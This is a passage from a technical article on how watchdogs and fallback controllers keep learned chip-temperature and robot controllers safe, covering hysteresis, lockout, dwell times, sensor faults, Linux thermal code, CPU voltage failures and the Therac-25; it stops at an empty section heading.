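Widening the band from 1 to 5 °C removes four-fifths of the trips and only slightly reduces the learned controller's running time. Near the bottom of the table, the chip cools slowly because it is almost at the temperature where the fallback would hold it.

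A wide band is much less of a drawback for a good controller. If the first trip had a temporary cause and the controller normally draws 7 W, the chip settles at 60 °C and doesn't trip again, so the controller loses 18 seconds only once.

### Lockout

If the re-enable temperature in the table were 40 °C or lower, the chip would never cool to it, and the fallback would stay in control permanently (a lockout).

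Warm air has the same effect. Under the 3 W fallback, the illustrative chip settles 15 °C above the air temperature. It takes 28 seconds to cool from 65 to 50 °C in air at 30 °C, and 55 seconds in air at 34 °C. Above 35 °C, it never reaches 50 °C. (With the leakage figures from the previous section, the boundary is 34 °C.) The chip is safe, far below its 95 °C limit, but it runs at the fallback's speed until the air cools or somebody intervenes. The owner may never find out why the machine is slow, so the watchdog should record how long the fallback has been active.

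To prevent this, the re-enable temperature has to be higher than the fallback's settling temperature in the hottest air the product will operate in, plus the sensor error. For a product rated for air up to 45 °C, the settling temperature is 60 °C and the sensor error is 1 °C, so the re-enable temperature has to be at least 61 °C. With a trip temperature of 65 °C, that leaves a band of at most 4 °C between re-enabling and tripping.

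The illustrative chip's trip temperature can safely be raised to 91 °C, and the re-enable temperature could then be 75 °C. In 45 °C air, the chip would cool from 91 °C to 75 °C in about 15 seconds. However, a bad controller would run for more of the time. In 25 °C air, the worst policy would be in control 73% of the time. This is still safe because the proof does not depend on how long the learned controller runs.

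### Dwell time

A dwell time is the minimum time the system must spend in one mode before switching again. With a re-enable temperature of 64 °C and no dwell time, the system could trip thousands of times an hour. If the fallback must also run for at least 20 seconds, the chip cools to about 49 °C in 25 °C air, so the cycle is almost the same as with the 65/50 °C band.

In 45 °C air, the 65/50 °C band locks the learned controller out, whereas the dwell rule returns control after 20 seconds, when the chip has cooled to about 62 °C. The worst policy then trips the watchdog again after about one second, so it is in control only 5% of the time. A controller that set a low enough power could stay in control.

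The dwell time must apply only to the return to the learned controller. If a watchdog that trips at 91 °C had to leave the learned controller in charge for 20 seconds first, the illustrative chip could reach 96.7 °C, above its limit.

Another reason to use dwell times is that switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even when each is stable by itself, because each switch may interrupt a correction halfway. A long enough stay in each mode prevents this instability. Jäger and colleagues chose the dwell time for their delivery robot by simulating the fallback from 11,907 starting positions on 100 random paths each. They counted the robot as settled once it had stayed within 10 centimetres of the path for 1.5 seconds. The slowest recovery in the region they used took 12.45 seconds, so they made that the dwell time for every recovery.

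On a track with sharp corners, the dwell rule removed almost all of the learned controller's speed advantage. The learned controller alone averaged 0.730 metres per second but strayed 1.375 metres from the path, exceeding the 1-metre limit. With the fallback and the dwell rule, the robot stayed within 0.708 metres but averaged only 0.492 metres per second, against 0.490 for the fallback alone. At that speed, the robot travels about 6 metres in the 12.45-second dwell, and the straight sections were only 7.5 to 10 metres long. If a corner triggered the fallback, the robot covered most of the next straight before the learned controller could resume.

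Jäger and colleagues also blame the small region where they let the learned controller operate. They suggest an average dwell time, which permits some quick switches if the time between switches is long enough on average, but needs closer monitoring.

### A measured lockout on a Raspberry Pi 5

Marasini and Zhou recorded a lockout on their fanless Raspberry Pi 5. Their scheduler isn't learned. It follows fixed rules, with numbers taken from measurements on the board, and moves between three caps on the clock frequency:

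| Change of cap | Condition |
|---|---|
| 2,400 to 1,800 MHz | Above 75 °C |
| 1,800 to 1,500 MHz | Above 79 °C |
| 1,500 to 1,800 MHz | Below 71 °C |
| 1,800 to 2,400 MHz | Below 68 °C |

Each hysteresis band had to be at least three times the standard deviation of the sensor noise, or 1.75 °C. The chosen bands, 7 and 8 °C, were much wider. The scheduler also had to stay in each state for at least 20 seconds and receive three suitable readings in a row, half a second apart, before switching to another.

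Marasini and Zhou compared this scheduler with a simpler one that used the same temperatures without the dwell time or the repeated readings. In all three half-hour runs, the simpler version dropped to 1,500 MHz early on. The chip then settled at 73.4 to 73.9 °C, but it had to be below 71 °C to speed up again, so it stayed at the lowest cap until the end.

The noise rule sets a minimum width for the band, but it doesn't guarantee that the chip can cool to the lower end. Here a threshold of 76 °C would have satisfied both requirements, because it is 2 °C above the highest settling temperature and 3 °C below the 79 °C trip.

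Marasini and Zhou credit the dwell time and repeated readings with avoiding the lockout. The full scheduler processed 6.8% more frames per second and spent 54.2% of its time at 1,800 MHz. But the waiting rules probably did more to delay the lockout than to prevent it, because the full scheduler had the same 71 °C threshold and so should also have got stuck at the lowest cap. In the run they describe in detail, it returned to 1,800 MHz late on, when the chip had cooled below its usual settling temperature. They don't explain why the chip got that cool, but the room may have cooled, since its temperature varied by a couple of degrees.

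The simpler version spent no time at 1,800 MHz. It seems to have jumped straight from the highest cap to the lowest, even though its reported peak was about 3 °C below the 79 °C threshold for the lowest cap. That jump may account for some of the 6.8%.

A separate test removed only the dwell time. The average frame rate barely changed (11.93 frames per second, against 11.82 with the dwell time), but the standard deviation between runs grew sixfold, from 0.070 to 0.426. One run stayed at 1,800 MHz to the end. The other two dropped to 1,500 MHz, one after 602 seconds and the other after 1,520, and never returned to 1,800 MHz. Three runs are few, but the pattern makes sense, because small differences in when a system enters a state can become large differences in the result if it can't leave that state.

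The 20-second dwell time may be too short for this board. Marasini and Zhou set it to twice a time constant of 10 seconds, which they measured from how quickly the *rate* of warming built up after a load started. A chip that heated as a single lump with that time constant would be almost at its final temperature after 50 seconds. In the test without a dwell time, the board took 140 to 189 seconds just to reach 75 °C, so its heat sink must respond far more slowly.

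Their dwell rule delays slowing down as well as speeding up. That is tolerable in a scheduler on a board that throttles itself at 85 °C, but a watchdog that is the last protection shouldn't delay slowing down.

### Releasing the cooling in steps

A bad controller reheats the chip quickly because it gets all its power back at once. When the illustrative chip cools to 50 °C and the limit jumps from 3 W to 15 W, the worst policy heats it back to 65 °C in 7.1 seconds. If the watchdog instead raised the limit by 2 W at a time and let the temperature settle after each step, the chip would settle at 50 °C with 5 W and 60 °C with 7 W. The watchdog would trip again only at 9 W. It could then hold the limit at 7 W, which the chip can sustain in the current conditions.

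According to the slides for *Thermal framework issues and limitations* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025), Linux's step-wise governor used to remove cooling one level at a time, the same way it adds it. Since kernel version 6.10, it has removed all cooling as soon as the temperature drops below the trip point. On a fully loaded processor, the temperature then overshoots.

According to the slides, after another change in the same version, a hysteresis band keeps the cooling on for longer and reduces performance. Developers can set the band to zero, but then the governor switches on and off repeatedly and generates too many interrupts. The slides propose a band that adapts to conditions, along with a time-based governor like Lezcano's.

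A patch posted in August 2025, *thermal* (Wysocki, 2025), instead lets the same governor remove one level of cooling when the temperature starts to fall, even if the chip is still above the threshold. At least one level above the minimum stays in place until the chip is below the threshold, so that the temperature keeps falling. Wysocki aims to stop performance from swinging between high and low, especially where the band is wide.

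This suits a governor that steers towards a target temperature. A watchdog that has just overridden a faulty controller has less need to act quickly, so it can wait until the re-enable temperature is reached before taking the first step.

### Return rules for robots

A robot's state has several variables, so the re-enable condition must be a region of states rather than a single temperature. In SOTER, a robot framework by Desai and colleagues, the programmer defines a "safer" region inside the safe one. The safe controller returns control only when the robot is in the safer region. That region must be chosen so that no sequence of actions starting there can take the robot out of the safe region within two checking intervals.

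For the illustrative chip, with a limit of 95 °C and checks every 0.1 seconds, the safer region could extend to 95 − 3.75 × 0.2 = 94.25 °C, before any allowance for sensor error. For this chip, SOTER would also take control away at that temperature. The rule guarantees the learned controller at least one interval in charge, only a tenth of a second, so it doesn't prevent chattering by itself. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a larger safer region gives the advanced controller more time but can also cause more switching, and they leave the choice to the programmer.

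SOTER's requirement that the safe controller always bring the system back to this region helps prevent lockout. The illustrative chip with a 65/50 °C band meets the requirement in air at 25 °C but fails it at 36 °C. A designer who checked it at the highest rated air temperature would find the lockout before the product shipped. SOTER also starts every system under the safe controller, so the advanced controller has to qualify for control at start-up, as it does after a trip.

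In their October 2026 design, Jäger and colleagues get a similar gap from a single number, the hysteresis ratio. The robot is recoverable while the fallback's Lyapunov function is below a value c, and the learned controller regains control only when the function is below c times the ratio. Because the function grows with the square of the robot's deviation, a ratio of 0.25 would halve the permitted deviation in every direction.

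None of these rules limits how many times the system can switch. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (Heydari Shahna, Kim and Mattila, 2026) sets such a limit for a robot driving to a destination. A quantity that can't be negative measures how far the robot is from finishing. The supervisor detects a bad learned action only after it has happened, so each bad action can increase this quantity, by an amount called a debt, before the recovery controller takes over. The recovery controller must then reduce the quantity by more than the largest possible debt before the learned controller may resume. Because the quantity can't fall below zero, this requirement limits the number of switches.

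Suppose the robot's distance from its goal is 10 when recovery starts, a bad action can add at most 1, and recovery must remove at least 3. Each full cycle of recovery and bad action then brings the robot at least 2 closer to its goal, so there can be at most five cycles.

In 20 matched simulations, the robot reached its goal every time with this rule and 18 times without it, a small difference. Heydari Shahna and colleagues also ran 24 trials on a 6,000 kg robot. Recovery took over in eight of them, and control returned successfully each time. They note that they haven't verified that the real robot meets the conditions of their proof.

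A chip can warm and cool indefinitely without progressing toward an endpoint, so any limit on the number of thermal cut-offs must be based on something other than progress.

### Has the controller's fault gone?

Cooling to the re-enable temperature doesn't show whether the cause of a trip has gone away. If the cause was temporary, such as an hour of direct sunlight or one unusually heavy program, it is sensible to let the chip cool and try the learned controller again. But if the controller is running on a board unlike the one it trained on, it will be just as wrong at 50 °C as it was at 65 °C.

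The number of trips is better evidence. Suppose the watchdog stops returning control after three trips in ten minutes. The worst policy trips the illustrative chip about every 25 seconds, so it reaches that limit 51 seconds after its first trip. A controller that trips once on a hot afternoon never reaches it. False trips count too, which is another reason to confirm a high reading before tripping. The count has to be stored where the learned controller can't reset it, and should survive a restart.

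A less strict version doubles the waiting time after each trip. Starting at 20 seconds, the first ten waits add up to 5.7 hours. In 25 °C air, the worst policy needs at most 11 seconds to reheat the chip from 40 to 65 °C, so it would be in control for less than two minutes in that time. A controller whose problem was temporary would eventually run again without anyone visiting the machine.

The strictest option is a latched cut-out, which stays tripped until a person resets it. Electrical engineers have long distinguished controls that need a manual reset from those that reset themselves, and IEC 60730, the international standard for automatic electrical controls in household and similar equipment, covers both. Many electric water heaters have both. A thermostat switches the heating element on and off, and a separate cut-out trips at a higher temperature and keeps the element off until somebody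 presses a button. If the water gets hot enough to trip the cut-out, the thermostat has probably failed and will still be faulty after the water cools.

Machinery designers usually require the operator to give a separate start command after a safety device is reset, so that the reset alone doesn't start the machine. For a learned controller, the equivalent would be to clear the trip first and re-enable the controller only after someone has looked at the log.

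*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the first Simplex systems, the advanced controller also stayed disabled after an unsafe command until a person re-enabled it. This is reasonable in a laboratory, or in a factory with a technician on site. It works badly for a thousand sensors on remote masts, where someone would have to travel to the sensor after each false trip. A combined rule suits most products. The controller comes back on automatically after the first few trips, but after any later trip it stays off until someone re-enables it.

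### Testing and retraining the controller before it returns

A watchdog can also simulate the learned controller before returning control to it. One version of Neural Simplex does this for a set number of steps and checks whether the controller would cause another trip. Phan and colleagues criticise SOTER's rule as too conservative because it accounts for every possible action, not just those this controller would take.

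On the illustrative chip, the worst policy heats the chip from 50 to 65 °C in 7.1 seconds. With a ten-second simulation, the watchdog would therefore not return control at 50 °C, only at about 42 °C. With an 11-second simulation, it would never return control in 25 °C air, because the fallback can't cool the chip far enough. A controller that requested 7 W would pass the check at once. If the simulation is wrong, the watchdog may return control too early or too late, but the trip threshold still protects the chip.

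Phan and colleagues use a simpler rule for a small rover. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the fallback has to take over when the nearest obstacle is 0.41 metres away. The learned controller resumes only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The gap between these two distances is a hysteresis band, which prevents the rover from triggering the fallback again for several steps.

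Neural Simplex also retrains the learned controller to try to remove the fault. While the fallback is in control, the learned controller keeps proposing actions, which are simulated but not carried out. It trains on the simulated results, with a large penalty for any action that would have led to an unrecoverable state.

Phan and colleagues tested training with and without the penalty on an inverted pendulum. When they replaced each unsafe action during training with the fallback's safe one, the trained controllers produced an unsafe action in all 1,000 test runs. When they kept the unsafe actions in the training data and penalised them, the trained controllers produced none. A controller that trains only on corrected actions gets no signal that its own were unsafe. A learned controller for a chip should therefore train on the actions that caused a trip, with a penalty attached, as well as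 on the fallback's subsequent actions.

The rover's controller had already trained for 5 million steps. In 10,000 further runs, the fallback took over in 456, which gave about 71,000 steps of retraining. Phan and colleagues then tested the controller without any protection, from the same 1,000 starting points each time:

| Retraining steps | Runs that reached an unsafe action | Runs that reached the target |
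|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 970 |

Retraining the controller for 71,000 steps helped more than continuing its original training for 3 million, probably because the retraining concentrated on situations where the controller had failed. But the improvement wasn't steady. After 20,000 steps of retraining, the average reward was slightly lower than at the start, and more runs timed out. The learned controller can also be switched back on before the retraining has finished. Even the final version reached an unsafe action in 8 runs on the same obstacle course it had trained on, so it still needed the fallback.

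The second experiment used a simulated artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. Its fallback switches off the insulin pump. Phan and colleagues deliberately stopped the controller's initial training early. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Without the fallback, the original controller reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 tests, and the retrained one in none. The paper reports 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 runs that each led to retraining.

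Both experiments were simulated, and the retraining used the same system model as the tests. On a real chip, the controller may have failed because the model was wrong, in which case more training on that model would repeat the mistake. The model would first need to be corrected using temperatures measured around the trip. Retraining also produces heat and takes computing power, which is limited on a chip running at its minimum frequency. ZeroDVFS avoids both problems by training on a separate server.

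### ZeroDVFS's staged release

On a new board, ZeroDVFS caps the frequency, which in effect returns control to the learned controller in stages. The cap rises from 50% to 65% to 80% of the maximum and is removed after 20 samples, but each step also requires a prediction error below 50%. Pivezhandi and colleagues also turn off random exploration during the early period, so the controller always uses the setting it currently rates best.

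Going from 10 to 20 samples barely changed the error, which rose from 60.9% to 62.3% on the Orin NX and fell from 69.2% to 67.2% on the RubikPi. After 20 samples, both boards should be free of all caps according to the sample count, but still at half speed according to the error rule.

The paper mentions much lower errors for 50 samples, but these are doubtful because the table it cites stops at 20. A sudden drop from 62% to 16% also doesn't fit the diminishing returns the paper describes beyond 10 to 20 samples.

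The two readings lead to very different temperatures. With the cube law and the leakage figures from the previous section, and ignoring the separate cap on the number of cores, the illustrative chip would settle at these temperatures under full load:

| Frequency cap | Switching power | Air at 25 °C | Air at 45 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 W | 35 °C | 58 °C |
| 65% | 3.0 W | 44 °C | 68 °C |
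| 80% | 5.6 W | 60 °C | 87 °C |
| None | 11 W | 100 °C | Runaway |

Up to 80%, this chip stays below 95 °C even in hot air, however poor the predictions are. Only the last step exposes it to a bad controller, so that step should have the strictest test, but the sample rule doesn't test it. The programs in these experiments run for 1 to 5 seconds, so 20 samples could take less than two minutes, and a board with a large heat sink might still be warming up by then.

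The error rule has a different weakness, because it measures how well the system predicts running times, which doesn't show whether the controller will keep the board cool. It would be better to raise the cap only after the board has run under heavy load at the current cap, without a trip, until its temperature stopped rising. The paper also doesn't mention lowering the cap after a trip. If the controller were switched back on with the cap one stage lower each time, a board that can't sustain full speed would settle at the highest cap it can sustain.

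## How can the protection itself fail?

The proof that a watchdog keeps a chip below its temperature limit depends on five conditions, and each has failed on real hardware. Even a watchdog that works perfectly can't protect a chip from damage unrelated to heat.

### Wrong readings

The proof assumes that the sensor is never wrong by more than a fixed amount. NXP's *i.MX93_1P87f Mask Set Errata* (2025) lists unexpected temperature readings among the known faults in one of the company's processors. According to Jacky Bai, an NXP engineer who wrote a workaround for Linux, a reading can be wrong in either direction and can fall outside the sensor's calibrated range. A reading that is too high causes a needless trip, and one that is too low can hide a real rise or return control to the learned controller while the chip is still hot.

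Bai's workaround rejects sudden jumps between readings. In the thermal model, the illustrative chip can't warm faster than 3.75 °C per second or, in air at 25 °C, cool faster than 3.5 °C per second, so its temperature changes by less than 0.4 °C between readings 0.1 seconds apart. If each reading can be wrong by 1 °C, two good readings in a row differ by at most about 2.4 °C, and the watchdog can reject any larger jump. A real chip with hot spots needs a looser limit. The watchdog should trip after two or three rejected readings in a row, because if it kept using the last good value indefinitely, a broken sensor would look like a steady temperature.

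*Thermal control updates for 7.2-rc1* (Wysocki, 2026) lists Bai's workaround and a fix for Qualcomm's sensors, which set a flag when a reading is valid. Priyansh Jain, who wrote the fix, explains that software reading the sensor at very short intervals could get a value that was still being updated, even though the flag was already set. The software now reads the flag and the temperature in a single operation. Before this fix, sampling faster to shorten the watchdog's delay could have made its readings less reliable.

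A sensor's readings can also drift slowly, without a sudden jump. Suppose the example chip's sensor ages until it reads 2 °C too low, on top of its normal error. The 91.25 °C threshold has no spare margin, so the chip could now reach 97 °C, 2 °C over its limit. A simple check is to compare all the sensors on the board at start-up after the machine has been off for several hours, when they should all read close to room temperature.

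A stuck reading is more dangerous because a sensor frozen at 60 °C will never trip a watchdog set to 91 °C. Real readings usually vary a little, so a value that stays exactly the same for minutes is suspicious. The watchdog can also test the sensor by changing the load. If the illustrative chip goes from 3 W to 15 W after settling at 40 °C, it warms by nearly 6 °C in two seconds, and the reading should rise with it.

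The temperature sensor controller on some Qualcomm chips can fail in a similar way. Patches from 2022, reproduced by the Linux news site LWN, address a "bad state" in which both its temperature readings and its interrupt status are invalid. The remedy is to reinitialise the controller. Interrupts are signals that can alert software when the temperature crosses a threshold, so a watchdog that relied on them as a backup for its readings could lose both at once.

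Extra sensors help if they fail independently. With two, the watchdog can act on the hotter reading. With three, it can use the middle reading, which works even if one sensor reads too high or too low. But Bai reports that the invalid readings can come from any of the i.MX93's remote measuring sites, so using three of them wouldn't rule out the fault. A different type of sensor beside the chip, with its own circuit, would be a better check even if it responded more slowly.

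### Monitoring that stops while the chip heats up

The watchdog also has to keep taking readings. Linux groups each sensor and its trip temperatures into a thermal zone. When a computer goes to sleep, Linux suspends the zones before the devices they monitor, and those devices keep producing heat. The Linux Plumbers Conference slides call this a "risk of thermal runaway" and propose leaving the zones on.

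If monitoring stopped while the illustrative chip was at 91 °C and drawing 15 W, the chip would pass 95 °C about 12 seconds later. Going to sleep should normally take less time than that, but a hung driver could keep a device running longer.

In April 2026, Wysocki moved the suspension of thermal zones closer to device suspension, mainly to avoid conflicts with programs still running at the earlier point. Torvalds merged the change for Linux 7.1 in *Pull thermal control updates from Rafael Wysocki*. It shortens the time when devices run without active thermal zones but doesn't eliminate it, because the zones still stop before the devices and restart after them. A hardware cut-off that stays on during sleep would cover the remaining time.

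A thermal zone can also fail to start. In the proof, the learned controller may take charge only after a reading below the threshold, but a sensor that isn't ready at start-up gives no reading. In a 2024 discussion of a fix by Wysocki, Lezcano explained that some zones made only one attempt. If it failed, the zone would "stay stuck silently", with no monitoring and no warning.

The fix made Linux keep retrying failed temperature readings, which filled the logs of machines whose sensors never responded. In a later change, Wysocki made Linux wait longer after each failure and eventually disable the zone, which user-space software can then re-enable. If the disabled zone has a critical trip point, Linux also logs a message for the operator.

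Linux responds to a dead sensor by no longer monitoring it. This is reasonable for a general-purpose kernel, since a board's configuration may list a sensor that doesn't exist. But a watchdog for a learned controller should trip when readings are missing and leave the fallback in control until they return.

### Voltage damage in AMD's Ryzen 7000 processors

A thermal cut-off limits only temperature, not voltage. In April 2023, owners of AMD's Ryzen 7000X3D processors reported burnt chips and motherboard sockets. In statements published by AnandTech, AMD first acknowledged reports that excess voltage during overclocking (running hardware faster than its official speed) might have caused the damage, then announced that it had found the root cause. New firmware would keep several of the chip's power supplies within specification, with a cap of 1.3 V on the "SoC voltage", which supplies parts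 of the chip such as the memory controller. Bonshor (2023), in *AMD Issues Second Statement on Ryzen 7000 Burnout Issues*, links the excess voltage to profiles that speed up the memory.

Burke, Clayton and Thang (2024), of the hardware-testing site Gamers Nexus, report that excess voltage over a long period broke down the thin insulating layers in the chips' transistors. The resulting short circuits heated the silicon until it melted. They add that the motherboards' current limits were far too high, and that the chips' own thermal protection may have been poor.

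Thermal protection probably couldn't have prevented the initial damage, because high voltage can wear out insulation at normal temperatures. Once a short had formed, it might have limited the burning, but only by cutting the power, since slowing the clock does little to reduce the current through a short.

The watchdog would also have had to be very fast, because a damaged chip can heat faster than the proof assumes. If a short put 100 W into silicon with a heat capacity of 0.5 J/°C (both figures invented), the silicon would gain up to 40 °C during a 0.2-second delay. A cap on voltage addresses the cause, and a fast over-current cut-off can limit the damage if the cap fails.

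### Intel's unstable desktop processors

Intel's 13th and 14th generation desktop processors also received excess voltage, but they became unstable instead of burning. Intel's *Link to Summary Article for Gen 13/14 K-SKU Desktop Processors* attributes the problem to incorrect voltage requests from an algorithm in the microcode, the low-level program inside the processor. As the damage built up, the processors needed a higher voltage to work reliably.

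In *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update*, Hannaford gives Intel's final diagnosis that the weak point was a clock circuit that aged quickly under high voltage and temperature. Hannaford lists four causes but doesn't discuss whether a thermal cut-off could have helped, so the last column here is an inference.

| Cause | Intel's remedy | Could a thermal cut-off have helped? |
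|---|---|---|
| Motherboard power settings above Intel's guidance | Intel's default settings | Partly, when the extra power made the chip hot |
| An algorithm that allowed high-performance states at high temperatures | Microcode update, June 2024 | Yes, with a low enough threshold |
| Microcode that requested high voltages too often and for too long | Microcode update, August 2024 | Only when the chip was also hot |
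| High voltage requests, especially during idle periods or light work | A further microcode update | No |

In the last case, the chip can stay cool because few of its circuits are switching. A voltage 10% too high increases switching power by 21%, which adds very little heat if the chip is almost idle. Intel later released another update after reports about computers that had run light work for days at a time.

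According to Intel, the effects of high voltage accumulate over time. The August update therefore limited requests above 1.55 V, but only as a preventive measure for processors that weren't yet unstable. A temperature watchdog can return control once the chip has cooled, but ageing from high voltage doesn't reverse in the same way, so a voltage limit has to be low enough for years of use, or the monitor has to add up the time spent at high voltage. Without such a limit, a learned controller that could choose voltages might shorten a chip's life and never trip the thermal watchdog.

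### Common-cause failure and the Therac-25

In a common-cause failure, a single fault disables both the controller and its guard. Suppose the learned controller would overheat the chip in one hour out of 1,000, and the watchdog is not working in one hour out of 1,000. If the two problems are unrelated, they coincide in one hour out of a million. But if a tenth of the watchdog's failures come from a kernel fault that also leaves the clock at a dangerous setting, they coincide in about one hour out of 10,000, a hundred times as often.

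The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine is a well-known example of the danger. Only 11 were in use, but they gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces what went wrong.

The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits to monitor the electron beam and mechanical interlocks to enforce safe operation. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, AECL, left out some of this hardware and relied more on software. The same software set up the treatment and checked the setup, and its tasks exchanged results through shared memory without proper synchronisation. A fault in the software could affect both the treatment and the checks on it.

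The Therac-20 had the same software error that was involved in the deaths in Tyler, Texas, but Leveson and Turner report that its hardware interlocks mitigated the consequences. No Therac-20 patient was injured. The two machines differed in other ways, but this is strong evidence for using an independent guard.

The Therac-25's radiation sensors also failed. The concentrated beam saturated its ion chambers, so they showed a low dose. A temperature sensor could fail in the same way if its range ended below the temperatures the chip might reach. Designers should test sensors in the worst conditions they have to detect, as well as in normal ones.

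AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, yet it assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the computer selecting the wrong energy, without giving a reason. After one accident, AECL blamed a small switch and later estimated that fixing it had made the machine safer by five orders of magnitude. Leveson and Turner suggest that AECL may have reached this figure by combining the switch's failure probability with those of the other interlocks, which again ignores the software. They recommend treating software as a single component. By that rule, a learned controller and a watchdog daemon on the same computer count as one layer of protection.

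The final repairs to the Therac-25 included a hardware circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse at an unsafe level, whatever the software does. But a hardware backup is independent only if software can't switch it off. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written decades later, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

A power supply shared by the watchdog and the chip it monitors is another common cause of failure. If a fault makes the chip draw too much current, the supply voltage may drop far enough to stop both. A separate supply for the watchdog prevents this. Designers can also use a power switch that stays on only while the watchdog holds it on, so the chip loses power if the watchdog does. This suits only machines that can lose power safely.

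### Limits that software can change

The proof no longer holds if software can change the watchdog's limits or switch it off, as may be possible on Texas Instruments' chips. This access has legitimate uses, such as calibration and testing. A routine in the Therac-25's software let operators change the interlock limits.

One remedy is to store the limit in fuses, tiny links that the manufacturer can permanently alter. Chips of the same design may need different trip temperatures, partly because manufacturing varies, but Linux's hardware description normally gives them all the same ones. The Linux Plumbers Conference slides propose reading each chip's own values from its fuses. This would make the limits more accurate but not necessarily secure, because software might still change the copy that Linux uses. The limit is secure only if the hardware compares the temperature with the fused value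 directly.

If a fused limit is wrong, the manufacturer can't correct it. AMD and Intel could improve voltage control in chips they had already sold because the rules were in firmware, but firmware fixes depend on other companies and on owners installing them. When burnouts reappeared with AMD's Ryzen 7 9800X3D, AMD blamed motherboard firmware that didn't follow its recommended limits, according to HotHardware's *AMD Explains Why Motherboard Makers Are At Fault For Burnt AM5 Chips*. HotHardware largely agrees but suspects that this may not be the full explanation. At least one burnout probably had a different cause. Burke and colleagues bought the burnt chip and its motherboard, and concluded that the owner had most likely installed the chip about a millimetre out of place, which short-circuited it.

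Intel's thermal monitor is a good compromise, since software can make it start earlier but not later. Some chips have lock bits, which make a setting read-only until the next restart. On those chips, trusted start-up code can set the limit and lock it before the learned controller loads.

### Emergency shutdowns that don't finish

The fallback can fail too. Marasini and Zhou's Raspberry Pi 5 still ran too hot in warm air at its lowest clock setting. Even a shutdown may not finish. When Linux detects a critical temperature, it normally starts an orderly shutdown, which gives programs a chance to close. Fatoum (2025), in *reboot*, describes a backup timer that forces the power off if the shutdown takes too long. But the kernel starts the timer only if the configured delay is greater than zero. Without the timer, a program that hangs during shutdown could leave the hot chip running.

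The delay also reduces the safety margin. If the illustrative chip were at 95 °C and kept drawing 15 W, it would reach 97 °C after ten seconds, so its critical temperature would have to be lower than 95 °C.

Some machines can't switch themselves off properly, so when they overheat, Linux can reboot them instead and leave the boot firmware to deal with the heat. Fatoum found that if the orderly reboot took too long, Linux tried to shut the machine down, which the designer had chosen to avoid. The fix forces a reboot instead. A companion patch lets users choose between rebooting and shutting down when the hardware description doesn't specify either. Rebooting cools the chip only if the boot firmware keeps its power low, so designers need to check that it does.

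### Periodic testing

The mistake Fatoum fixed was in code that runs only in an emergency, after an orderly reboot has failed. Normal use would be unlikely to reveal either that mistake or a watchdog that has failed silently.

If such faults occur λ times a year and the owner tests the watchdog every T years, a fault lasts T/2 years on average before a test finds it, so the watchdog is out of action about λT/2 of the time. With one fault every ten years, this is 5% of the time with yearly tests and about 0.1% with weekly ones. With no tests, the watchdog has a 63% chance of failing by the end of its tenth year. The resulting risk also depends on how often the watchdog has to intervene.

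A test of the watchdog should cover everything from the sensor to the power switch. Feeding the software a false temperature checks only its logic. A better test is to lower the threshold below the chip's current temperature and measure how quickly the clock speed falls. If the chip is at 70 °C, for example, a temporary threshold of 60 °C should trip the watchdog at once. The test must then restore the normal threshold, and fixed hardware should prevent any setting above the maximum. Comparing the sensor with a second one can check that its readings are accurate.

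A long record without accidents is no substitute for testing the protection. Therac-25 radiotherapy machines had run for thousands of hours in the factory and in hospitals, but their software errors caused harm only when an operator did something within a very short time window. A physicist quoted by Leveson and Turner said that many hospitals tested the interlocks on their radiotherapy machines during commissioning, but few could assess the whole safety design. A test at installation also can't detect a part that fails later. A car or drone can test its power cut-off at each start, before it moves, because briefly cutting power to the computer does no harm then.

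## Does the controller's accuracy still matter once a watchdog is in place?

Accuracy still matters because it determines how fast the machine runs and how often the watchdog has to act, even though the temperature bound is the same for an accurate controller and a bad one. Relying on the watchdog more often also makes overheating more likely, because the watchdog may have failed when it is needed.

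### What it costs to run into built-in protection

Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing at the Edge*, measured how much thermal throttling slows a model on a Raspberry Pi 5 with its official fan, in a room at about 20 °C. In three half-hour sessions, the board's main processor ran a small language model that answers questions about pictures. The board began to throttle at around 85 °C, after 14 to 17 minutes, so a ten-minute test would have missed the slowdown. The model produced about 5.8 tokens per second in the first five minutes and 4.4 in the last five, a drop of about 24%.

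The same model ran on a separate accelerator board at 53 to 55 °C and never slowed down. The main processor can't sustain its full speed with this cooling, so a better frequency controller could only improve how the processor slows down.

Throttling can cause much longer delays in hot surroundings. *ThermE* describes a 150-minute test of a language model on a Jetson AGX Orin in a chamber at 48 °C. The board's own protection first cut the graphics clock after 22 minutes, at 98.56 °C, when most of the margin below its temperature limit had gone. From 45 minutes onwards, users would have waited 2.43 times as long for the first token of an answer and 1.11 times as long for each later one. The clocks recovered only after a restart, so the throttling resembled a lockout.

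### Managing the headroom in advance

The system in *ThermE* tries to use the headroom more carefully. Every two seconds it considers combinations of processor, graphics and memory frequencies, each with a cap on how many tokens to process next. It then does three things:

- It estimates the heat from each combination, using the language model's structure and the requests waiting for an answer.
- It forecasts the temperature of each part of the chip up to 64 seconds ahead and adds a margin for forecast error.
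- It searches sequences of three decisions, rejects any that might cross a hard temperature limit, and applies the first step of the best one.

If the forecast fails, the system falls back to a conservative fixed setting. The board's own protection stays on throughout.

In a chamber at 65 °C, this cut the wait for the first token by 40.55% and the time per later token by 12.17%, compared with the server program vLLM under the board's default governors. The system missed its response-time targets 5.7% of the time, compared with 12.3% for the best alternative and 31.4% for vLLM.

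The gain came from using the available thermal headroom for the work that most affected response times, not from staying cool. The system first throttled after 29.7 seconds, compared with 63.1 for vLLM, and its graphics chip drew about 50% more power.

In further tests, missed targets rose by 14%, from 5.7% to about 6.5%, when the forecast ignored heat passing between parts of the chip. They rose by 48% when a full numerical simulation replaced the fast forecast, probably because the simulation took too long. A more accurate forecast therefore helps the controller only if it arrives in time.

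### Is it enough to rank the settings correctly?

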